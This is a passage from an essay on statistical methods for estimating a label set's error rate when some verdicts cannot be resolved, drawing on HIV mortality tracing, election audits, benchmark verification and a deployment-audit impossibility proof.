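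| Wrong as often as the resolved ones | 600 | 7.6% |
| All wrong | 950 | 11.1% |

The bounds are 6.1% and 11.1%. Leaving the unresolved items out of the Horvitz-Thompson sum without changing the weights gives the lower bound, because an item that adds nothing to the sum counts as correct.

Horowitz and Manski (1995) argue that when answers are missing, one usually cannot calculate a single figure without untestable assumptions, but can still calculate bounds. According to *Combining Double Sampling and Bounds to Address Nonignorable Missing Outcomes* (Coppock, Gerber and colleagues, 2017), statisticians were using worst-case bounds by 1950, and Charles Manski popularized them in economics from 1990. The bounds are "sharp", meaning that nobody can narrow them without more data or another assumption.

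The gap between the bounds is the share of the list that is hard times the share of hard items that are unresolved, which is 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.05, or 5 points. It doesn't depend on sample size. If the user tried all 2,000 hard items and a quarter stayed unresolved, sampling error in that stratum would disappear, but the bounds would still be 5 points apart. When Coppock and colleagues enlarged the sample a hundredfold in a simulation, the confidence interval shrank but the gap between the bounds did not.

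*Partial Identification of Probability Distributions* (Manski, 2003) treats uncertainty from missing data separately from uncertainty from sampling. The lower bound has a standard error of 0.78 points and the upper bound 0.87. Extending each bound outward by 1.645 standard errors gives an interval from 4.8% to 12.5% that contains the true rate with about 95% confidence. The multiplier is 1.645 instead of 1.96 because the true rate can't be close to both bounds at once. Of the interval's 7.7 points, 5 come from missing verdicts and 2.7 from sampling.

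Each unresolved easy item widens the bounds more than an unresolved hard one, because it represents 20 items instead of 10. Easy items also take less work to resolve, so it is worth trying to resolve them all.

A random follow-up narrows the bounds considerably. After the specialist's work above, the hard stratum has at least 45 × 10 + 10 × 20 = 650 wrong labels and at most 100 more, so the bounds for the list are 8.1% and 9.1%. With 25 specialist attempts, the width has fallen from 5 percentage points to 1. Coppock and colleagues saw a similar improvement in an experiment on how news articles about political division affect readers' views. Of 1,980 people, 536 didn't complete a second survey, and the bounds on the effect were −1.54 and 1.71 points on a scale from 0 to 6. The researchers offered $4 instead of $1 to a random 100 of the 536, and 72 answered, which narrowed the bounds to −0.34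 and 0.57.

This requires the follow-up to produce the same answer that a successful first attempt would have. A larger payment might change people's answers. A specialist might have a stricter idea of what makes a label wrong than the first expert, so both should work from the same written definition.

If the bounds are still too wide to be useful, Coppock and colleagues suggest varying the assumption gradually. The user assumes nothing about a share δ of the unresolved items, and assumes that the rest are wrong as often as the resolved ones. In the running example, before any follow-up, the bounds are (7.6 − 1.5δ)% and (7.6 + 3.5δ)%, or 7.3% and 8.3% when δ is 0.2. A reader who finds 0.2 too optimistic can use a larger value.

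A model's guesses can also narrow the bounds. Chen, Simchi-Levi and Xiong (2026), in *AI-Generated Measurements for Identification and Inference with Missing Data*, used language models to read customer-service conversations for which the customer's rating might be missing. They assumed that, among customers with the same true rating and the same recorded features, a model's output is unrelated to whether the customer left a rating. This does not require the guesses to be accurate. In tests that combined real conversations with simulated data, the models' output narrowed the bounds by about 89%.

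For a yes-or-no verdict, the idea can be written as one equation. Suppose a model flags 80% of the wrong labels and 3% of the right ones among the resolved hard items, and flags 25 of the 50 unresolved items. If it is equally accurate on both groups and a share q of the unresolved labels is wrong, then 0.8q + 0.03(1 − q) = 0.5. This makes q about 61%, or roughly 31 wrong labels, and the estimate for the list about 9.2%. The assumption of equal accuracy is questionable for hard items, because an item too ambiguous for the expert may well be hard for the model too. The model would then be less accurate on the unresolved items, where the user relies on it.

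### Tracing lost patients in Zambia

Holmes, Sikazwe and colleagues (2018) faced the same problem on a large scale in *Estimated mortality on HIV treatment*, when they wanted to know how many adults on HIV treatment in four Zambian provinces were dying. Clinics miss most of these deaths because many happen outside the health system, so a patient who has died looks like one who has stopped coming. The clinics had recorded 1% of the 165,464 patients as dead and had lost track of 28,111 (17%), who were more than 90 days late for an appointment.

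The researchers chose clinics at random, giving larger ones a higher chance, and then drew a random sample of lost patients at each, for a total of 2,892 people to trace. Health workers searched records, telephoned, and travelled by bicycle, motorcycle or bus to ask in person, making at least three attempts for each patient. The workers received the names in random order, in blocks of 25, so that a clinic that didn't finish its list would still have traced a random part of it.

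They established whether 2,163 of the 2,892 were alive, and 17% of the lost patients had died. After weighting, estimated two-year mortality rose from 1.9% to 7.0% (95% interval 5.7% to 8.4%). The revised rate was three times the recorded one in two provinces and eight times in Lusaka, the province that contains the capital, so the clinics' own figures did not reliably show where patients were dying.

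The tracers could not establish what had happened to the remaining 729 people, a quarter of the sample, and the share they resolved ranged from 54% to 93% across clinics. The estimate of 7.0% in effect assumes that these 729 people died at the same rate as those whose status is known. Holmes and colleagues acknowledge that this could have biased the results, but found no differences between the two groups in social or clinical characteristics. This is only modest reassurance, because a death could itself make someone easier to trace, if neighbours remember it, or harder, if the family has moved away.

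The published figures allow rough bounds on the share of all patients who had died. If everyone the tracers couldn't resolve was alive, about 13% of the lost patients were dead, and if all of them had died, about 38% were. Multiplying by the 17% who were lost and adding the 1% already recorded gives:

| Assumption | Share of all patients dead |
|---|---|
| No tracing, every lost patient alive | 1% |
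| Traced, every unresolved patient alive | 3.2% |
| Traced, unresolved patients like the resolved ones | 3.9% |
| Traced, every unresolved patient dead | 7.4% |
| No tracing, every lost patient dead | 18% |

These figures ignore sampling error and the weights for each clinic, and they are not bounds on the two-year rate, which also depends on how long each patient had been in treatment. But even the lowest figure after tracing is about three times what the clinics had recorded, so the clinics did undercount. The size of the undercount remains uncertain because of the missing quarter.

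In an earlier study in Kenya, estimated mortality was much lower without weights. *Sampling-Based Approaches to Improve Estimation of Mortality among Patient Dropouts* (Yiannoutsos, An and colleagues, 2008) covered 8,977 patients, of whom 3,624 dropped out. Outreach workers looked for 1,143 of the dropouts and found out what had happened to 621. The recorded one-year mortality was 1.7%. Adding the deaths that the outreach workers discovered raised it to 2.8%, whereas weighting them gave 9.2% or 9.9%, depending on the method. The unweighted figure was lower because it counted each dropout with a known outcome only once, although each represented about six dropouts.

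The Kenyan estimate is weaker than the Zambian one because the workers gave priority to patients who had recently started treatment, and nobody recorded why they hadn't looked for others. The workers also found fewer than 55% of the 1,143, so even if these had been a random sample, bounds on the share of patients who had died would be about 18 points wide.

### Counting unresolved items as errors

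A user who only has to decide whether to open a gate may not need a best estimate, and can instead count every unresolved item as an error and use the upper bound, which is 11.1% in the running example. If the labels pass on that basis, they would pass however the unresolved items were resolved. Counting these items as errors also removes any temptation to leave awkward ones unresolved.

Election auditors use the same rule. In a risk-limiting audit, officials compare randomly chosen paper ballots with the announced result, and count every ballot by hand unless the evidence for the winner is strong enough. They draw the sample from a manifest, a list of where all the ballots are, which may contain errors. *Limiting Risk by Turning Manifest Phantoms into Evil Zombies* (Bañuelos and Stark, 2012) proposes that when officials can't find a ballot they have drawn, they treat it as an "evil zombie",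 a ballot with whichever vote would most weaken the evidence for the winner.

Suppose voters cast 23,000 ballots but the manifest lists only 22,371. Bañuelos and Stark prove that an auditor can add 629 imaginary entries to the manifest, draw from all 23,000, and assume the worst only about the imaginary entries drawn, which would be about 11 in a sample of 400. The auditor doesn't have to subtract all 629 missing ballots from the winner's margin. The method is safe because if the real missing ballots replaced the imaginary entries, every ballot would have the right chance of selection, and none could count against the winner more than the entry it replaced. The evidence for the winner therefore can't look stronger than it would with a correct manifest. *MERGE* (2024), a design for voting in person at remote locations, applies the rule to paper ballots delayed or lost in the post.

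The worst case for an unresolved item depends on the question. For a gate, it is that the label is wrong. To show that one overseer is better than another, the user would have to assume that the supposedly better one was wrong and the other right on every unresolved item.

The rule can use up the user's whole allowance for errors. The 50 unresolved items represent 500 on the list, which is the most errors the user can tolerate, so even if every other label were right there would be no room for sampling error. PCAOB's *AS 2315*, the American standard on audit sampling, partly avoids this problem. The auditor first checks whether treating the unexamined items as misstated would change the conclusion, and looks for other evidence only if it would. The auditor also considers why the items couldn't be examined, since missing paperwork may be a sign of fraud.

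The 50 items make no difference to the gate that accepts all 10,000 labels. Even if every one of them is correct, the upper confidence limit is 7.4%, so the gate stays shut and the user can save the specialist's fee. Unresolved items can change the result for the gate that accepts only easy and moderately hard labels. Suppose 20 of the 100 moderately hard items in the sample are unresolved and 8 of the other 80 are wrong. Reweighting gives an upper limit of about 4%, which passes, but counting the 20 as errors gives 6.2%, which fails. Sending all 20 to a specialist is worthwhile in this case. Ten correct labels would be enough to bring the limit just below 5%, even with the other 10 counted as wrong, and the user could then open the gate.

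## Cases that no budget can resolve

In the running example, the specialist could not settle five of the 25 hard items in the follow-up. A rarer kind of expert or a week of archival research might settle some of them. Others may be *unresolvable*, meaning that no available effort would produce a verdict. Another attempt may be worth paying for when an item is merely expensive to settle, but if the item is unresolvable, it wastes the fee and may push the expert into guessing.

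To tell unresolvable items from those that only need a large enough budget, the user can write down four things about each open item: what would count as a right answer, what evidence would establish it, who could judge that evidence, and when the verdict would arrive. If the user can fill in all four in time for the decision, enough budget can resolve the item. If nobody can fill in one of them, that is why the item is unresolvable. The answers can change, as they have for many mathematical claims now that checking proofs takes fewer resources.

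Some disagreements that look permanent can be resolved by paying for more work. *Beyond Agreement* (2025) describes a project in which two experts separately judged whether examples were factually consistent, then discussed every case on which they differed. Their chance-corrected agreement rose from 0.486 to 0.851. More spending can often also resolve disagreements caused by missing information. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (2026) examined why doctors disagreed about AI answers to health questions. Gaps in the information multiplied the odds of disagreement by about 2.5, while genuine medical ambiguity had no detectable effect. But the gaps explained only about 3% of the variation, and the study found no cause for most of the rest, so a user can't assume that supplying more context will settle most disputed items.

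### Questions with more than one right answer

*A Framework for Evaluating LLMs Under Task Indeterminacy* describes two ways a question can lack a single right answer. A question is ambiguous if it gives too little context to work out what the speaker meant, and vague if it depends on a poorly defined concept, such as "stereotype". Someone may be able to supply the missing context, but a vague concept needs a definition, and experts can reasonably prefer different ones.

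*ToxiREX* (2026) is a dataset of toxic comments whose annotators reviewed their disagreements and sorted them by cause. They had originally given identical answers for 34% to 82% of comments, depending on the question. In many other cases, they accepted that a colleague's different answer was equally correct. Counting those cases as agreement and correcting errors raised the figure to at least 72% for every question. Most of the remaining disagreements were subjective, meaning that the annotators still disagreed but recognized their colleagues' readings as valid.

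The user can show each expert the other's label and ask whether it is also correct. If both say yes, the item has more than one right answer, and a third expert can't break the tie.

Experts who must choose a single label can't report that either label is reasonable, and their choices can mislead the user. Suppose that 70 of 100 comments are clearly toxic or clearly harmless, and that either label is reasonable for the other 30. Human raters, who must pick one, call all 30 harmless. Model A labels the 70 clear comments correctly and calls the other 30 toxic, so it matches the humans on 70 comments. Model B gets 10 of the clear comments wrong but calls the other 30 harmless, so it matches them on 90. A user who counts matches would choose B, even though A made no mistakes.

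Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, found that this can happen in practice. They compared nine commercial models as judges on 11 rating tasks. Judges selected by their agreement with forced choices performed up to 31% worse than those selected with ratings in which people could mark every reasonable answer. The same problem would arise in the running example if an expert had to pick one label, because the user would count the overseer's label as wrong whenever it was different but equally acceptable.

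### Experts who keep disagreeing

Sometimes each expert believes there is a right answer and that the others have missed it. Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI*, asked three psychiatrists to rate 360 AI responses to invented messages about mental health problems. The psychiatrists had similar training and used the same scoring guide. Their reliability was between 0.09 and 0.30, where 1 is perfect and 0.40 is the usual minimum. They disagreed most about suicide and self-harm, where a mistake could be fatal, and least about attention-deficit disorder.

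Some raters also scored consistently higher than others, by up to 1.69 points on a five-point scale. In interviews, the psychiatrists explained their ratings by different clinical philosophies, which put safety, engagement with the user or cultural context first. Averaging their scores would produce a compromise that matches none of these philosophies. The study had only three raters, and they worked independently, so discussion might have closed some of the gaps.

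To test for lasting disagreement, the user can give the experts the same information, let them discuss the item, and ask each one again some weeks later. An expert who was careless or unsure will often change their answer. If the experts repeat their answers and justify them by principles the others reject, further discussion is unlikely to help.

Paying for one more opinion wouldn't settle the matter either. Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty* that when two doctors disagree and a third decides, the result is just another doctor's opinion, since a different third doctor might have decided the other way. They also show that if a share p of experts chooses the majority label, another expert from the same group will match it with probability p. An expert's expected accuracy on items that split a panel three to two is therefore 60%,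 compared with 50% for a coin toss.

Their data on chest X-rays fit this prediction. Five radiologists set the reference answers, and three others took the test. The three were right about 95% of the time when the first five had all agreed, and about 63% when the five had split three to two. On evenly divided items, an error rate measured against the majority mostly reflects how divided the experts are. A weak overseer as good as a radiologist would appear to get about 40% of the three-to-two cases wrong.

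Using majority labels can also make a gate's guarantee misleading. In *Conformal prediction under ambiguous ground truth*, Stutz, Roy and colleagues (2023) studied a model that looks at photographs of a patient's skin and lists which of 419 conditions the patient might have. Dermatologists had ranked the conditions they found plausible for each of 1,949 cases, and the researchers converted these rankings into probabilities. They first calibrated the model in the usual way, treating the most probable condition as the correct one, so that the model's list would include it 73% of the time. The lists met this target, but the conditions on them accounted for an average of only 62% of the probability derived from the dermatologists' rankings.

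To fix this, they draw several labels for each calibration case, in proportion to these probabilities, and calibrate on all of them. With ten labels per case, average coverage reached 73%, but the average list grew from 2.66 conditions to 4.57. The proven guarantee for this version is 46%, because the ten labels come from the same case and are not independent. A variant that sets aside half of the calibration data has a guarantee close to 73%. Both guarantees concern the dermatologists' opinions, because most patients' true conditions were unknown.

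### Lost evidence, late outcomes and unqualified judges

Those skin cases also show how an item that is expensive to verify can become impossible to verify. While a patient has a rash, a doctor might settle the diagnosis with an invasive and costly test. Once the rash has healed and only a photograph remains, the test can no longer be done. Other outcomes were never observable, such as whether a defendant held in jail would have reoffended if released. To check for either problem, the user can ask whether a right label and a wrong one would have left different evidence, and whether anyone can still examine it.

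An outcome may also come *after the decision*. If the overseer has labelled a software update as safe for a year and training starts next month, the outcome will be known 11 months too late. The user can identify these items by comparing each item's maturity date with the date of the decision. They are unresolvable only for this decision, so the user should still follow them and use the results for the next one. Many effects of AI advice also appear too late. Jafari and colleagues note that the consequences of a response about mental health unfold over months and years, so raters can't see them.

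Finally, there may be *no competent judge*. For example, reviewers might all overlook the same gap in a long argument that a new AI system is safe, of the kind Bowkis and colleagues worry about. The user can test reviewers by planting flaws in some arguments already known to be sound and mixing these with the rest. Reviewers who can't tell the flawed arguments from the sound ones are not competent to judge that kind of item. Passing the test is weaker evidence, because planted flaws may be easier to find than natural ones.

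### The 689 uncertain exam questions

In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried to settle every question in Humanity's Last Exam, a widely used test of 2,500 expert-level questions for AI models. Critics had reported many errors in the test. *About accuracy in Humanity’s Last Exam* (Ríos, 2025) reports that researchers at FutureHouse, which builds AI tools for scientists, checked 321 of its chemistry and biology questions. Published research contradicted about 30% of the official answers and supported about 50%. The other 20% depended on interpretation.

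Zhai and colleagues worked in two stages. In the first, outside experts judged each question, answer and explanation, while several AI models attempted the question eight times. In-house experts weighed the results and approved 668 questions without changes. In the second, two independent teams proposed repairs to the flawed questions that seemed fixable, and in-house experts chose or combined the best versions, which produced another 1,143 usable questions.

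| Result | Questions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Verified as written | 668 | 26.7% |
| Revised and verified | 1,143 | 45.7% |
| Uncertain | 689 | 27.6% |

After the repairs, the models' accuracy rose by 30 to 40 percentage points on questions whose wording or answer had changed, which means many of their apparent mistakes were due to errors in the exam.

Zhai and colleagues give four reasons for leaving a question uncertain. Settling it would require non-standard assumptions, an authoritative outside reference, the end of a dispute among experts, or knowledge beyond the project's scope. A question that depends on a non-standard assumption may have more than one right answer, and one that experts continue to dispute may have no answer they all accept. But a larger budget may be enough to obtain a missing reference or specialist. Each uncertain question has a tag naming the kind of expertise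 it needs.

Some of the 689 uncertain questions may be resolvable. The project attempted repairs only in mathematics, physics, chemistry, biomedicine and computer science, and generally left questions from fields where answers are harder to check as uncertain. It also preferred excluding a good question to including a flawed one, which is sensible for an exam but makes the uncertain group larger.

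A random follow-up would estimate the difference. Suppose someone drew 50 of the 689 at random, hired the specialists named in the tags, and got answers to 40. That would suggest that about a fifth of the 689, or 138 questions, would remain open after specialist review, which is 5.5% of the exam instead of 27.6%.

### Two worlds with the same record

For some items, one can prove that no analysis of the available evidence can give a reliable verdict. *Post-Audit Mirage* (Behera and Payal, 2026) gives such a proof for decisions about whether to deploy a change proposed by an AI agent.

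In one example, a hospital is testing a rule that gives on-call clinicians temporary permission to export data. The test record contains approved requests, completed tasks and no violations. In one possible world, the hospital's system cancels every permission before the next shift, and the rule is safe. In another, a separate program renews some of the permissions, and a later change sends more records from a small group of patients through the sessions with renewed permissions, which harms the group. The record is identical in both worlds because it does not include the settings that distinguish them.

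Suppose a decision rule approves the change with probability p, rejects it with probability q and abstains with probability r. The rule can use any calculation, including a random one, but it has the same input in both worlds, so p, q and r are the same in both. Approving is an error in the harmful world, which makes the error rate there p. Rejecting is an error in the safe world, which makes the error rate there q. Since p + q = 1 − r, the larger of the two is at least

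(1 − r) / 2.

A rule that abstains 20% of the time must therefore err at least 40% of the time in one of the worlds. A rule that never abstains must err at least half the time in one of them, so a coin toss has the lowest worst-case error of any such rule. The same argument applies to a label if the evidence would look the same whether the label was right or wrong. More experts or a better model can't help if they examine only that evidence.

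The theorem concerns the worse of the two worlds, but one may be much more likely than the other. If the hospital knows that 99% of similar changes were safe, it could approve them all and seldom be wrong, but that figure would have to come from outside the record. The hospital might also decide that harm to patients is much worse than a delay and reject every change it is unsure about. This policy is reasonable, but it rests on how bad each error would be, not on evidence that the change is harmful. Behera and Payal don't estimate how often this problem arises in real audits. They built 272 pairs of simulated worlds with identical records and confirmed that none of nine decision rules could distinguish the two worlds in a pair.

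Resolving such a case requires evidence that would differ between the two possibilities. In the hospital example, the test record could not resolve the item, but someone could resolve it by reading the renewal program's settings, which might take only a few minutes. If no such evidence is available before the change, the remaining option is to observe what happens afterwards, ideally during a limited release.

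Behera and Payal propose a monitor that records whether each new case led to harm and which group it affected. It approves the change only if the upper limit on the harm rate is at or below a threshold in every group, and rejects it if the lower limit is above the threshold in any group. Otherwise it reports that it can't decide. After n outcomes from one of G groups, the limits are the observed harm rate plus or minus

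√( ln(2Gn(n + 1)/α) / 2n ),

where α is the tolerated chance that any of the limits is ever wrong. The user can check these limits at any time. They require that outcomes are independent, that each group's harm rate stays constant, that the user lists every group in advance, and that harmful outcomes are no more likely than others to go unrecorded.

With two groups and α at 5%, approving a change whose harm rate is 10 points below the threshold takes about 900 outcomes from each group. If the rate is only 2.5 points below, it takes about 19,000 from each. If one group accounts for 2% of cases, collecting 900 outcomes from it takes about 45,000 cases in total. Behera and Payal simulated 18 combinations of safety margin, group size and missing data. The monitor met their accuracy requirements within 20,000 observations in only four combinations, while a more efficient method that also allows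 repeated checking did so in nine.

When verdicts would otherwise arrive after the decision, a small release can produce new outcomes in time to settle some of them. New outcomes don't help if the question has several right answers, and they can't recover a lost record. A release may also expose people to the harm that the user wants to prevent.

### Choosing a response

The best response depends on why the item is unresolvable:

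| Cause | What the user can do |
|---|---|
| More than one right answer | Accept any of the right labels, or rewrite the question |
| Lasting disagreement among experts | Keep the range of opinions, or state whose standard applies |
| Lost or unobservable evidence | Report bounds, and save the evidence for future items |
| Outcome after the decision | Leave the label out for now, and follow the item to its maturity date |
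| No competent judge | Leave the label out, or divide the task into parts that someone can check |

*Redefining the target* works well when people confuse neighbouring categories. *Small Data in Long-Term Environmental Vision* (2026) compared crowd labels for camera frames with a single annotator's reference labels. When the reference label was "cloudy", 21% of votes agreed and 59% were for "obscured". Both categories had written definitions, but the boundary still depended on haze, light and cloud texture. The study recommends making categories only as fine as people's measured agreement supports, and reporting accuracy on a simple good-or-poor scale alongside exact accuracy.

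The user risks replacing an important question with an easier one. "No reviewer found a security flaw" is easier to settle than "this program is secure", but an attacker can exploit a flaw that the reviewers missed. The user should choose the new question before seeing how the overseer scores on it, and report how many items the original question left unsettled.

*Keeping several labels* preserves information that a vote would discard. It suits training methods that can use several labels or a probability for each. But an expert's mistake can look like a minority opinion, so someone should first remove clear errors, as the ToxiREX annotators did. The result may also be less useful, because a list averaging 4.57 possible skin conditions reflects the uncertainty more faithfully than one averaging 2.66 but leaves the doctor with more to rule out.

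*Abstaining on a recognizable class* keeps unresolvable items away from the gate. The user must recognize the class from information available for every item, such as its topic or maturity date. Suppose the sample suggests that 100 of the 2,000 hard items are unresolvable and 80 of these are among 300 predictions due after training starts. Excluding all 300 would leave about 20 unresolvable items among the other 9,700 labels. This would shrink the gap between the bounds on the error rate from 1 percentage point to 0.2, but it would also exclude about 220 labels that experts could have checked.

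A rule may fit a handful of unresolvable items by chance, so the user should test it on a fresh sample. Often no good rule exists. In the HealthBench study, medical specialty, wording and the content of the conversations predicted only a little of the disagreement.

The user can always *state the uncovered share*, and should do so whatever else they choose. The statement should give the number of labels that the error rate doesn't cover, the reasons, and the effect on the bounds. This prevents readers from assuming that the error rate applies to every label, though it doesn't make the uncovered labels any safer.

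### Estimating the unresolvable share

Random sampling can estimate how many of these items there are, though it can't settle them. The five items that the specialist couldn't settle each have a weight of 20, so they represent about 100 items, which is 5% of the hard stratum and 1% of the list. With only five items, the 95% interval runs from roughly 30 to 230. If the user sent all 50 unresolved items to the specialist, who couldn't settle 10 of them, the estimate would still be 100, with an interval from about 50 to 180.

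A calibration set of items with trusted answers can't provide this estimate because it contains no unresolvable items. The random sample includes them at a known rate because drawing an item doesn't require knowing whether it is answerable.

The user can also sort the five items by cause. If three have more than one right answer and two depend on lost records, then about 60 items on the list have the first problem and about 40 have the second. These estimates are very rough, but they can guide the next step. Letting experts mark several labels might settle most of the 60. The 40 would stay open, and the user could only keep better records in future.

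The estimate of 100 counts items that remain open after a particular set of attempts, so it will be too high if another specialist could settle some of them. It will be too low if experts guessed instead of choosing "can't tell". To check for guessing, the user can have a second expert independently judge a random sample of the settled hard items. If the two experts often disagree and can't explain why, some of the verdicts were probably guesses, and the user should treat those items as unresolved.
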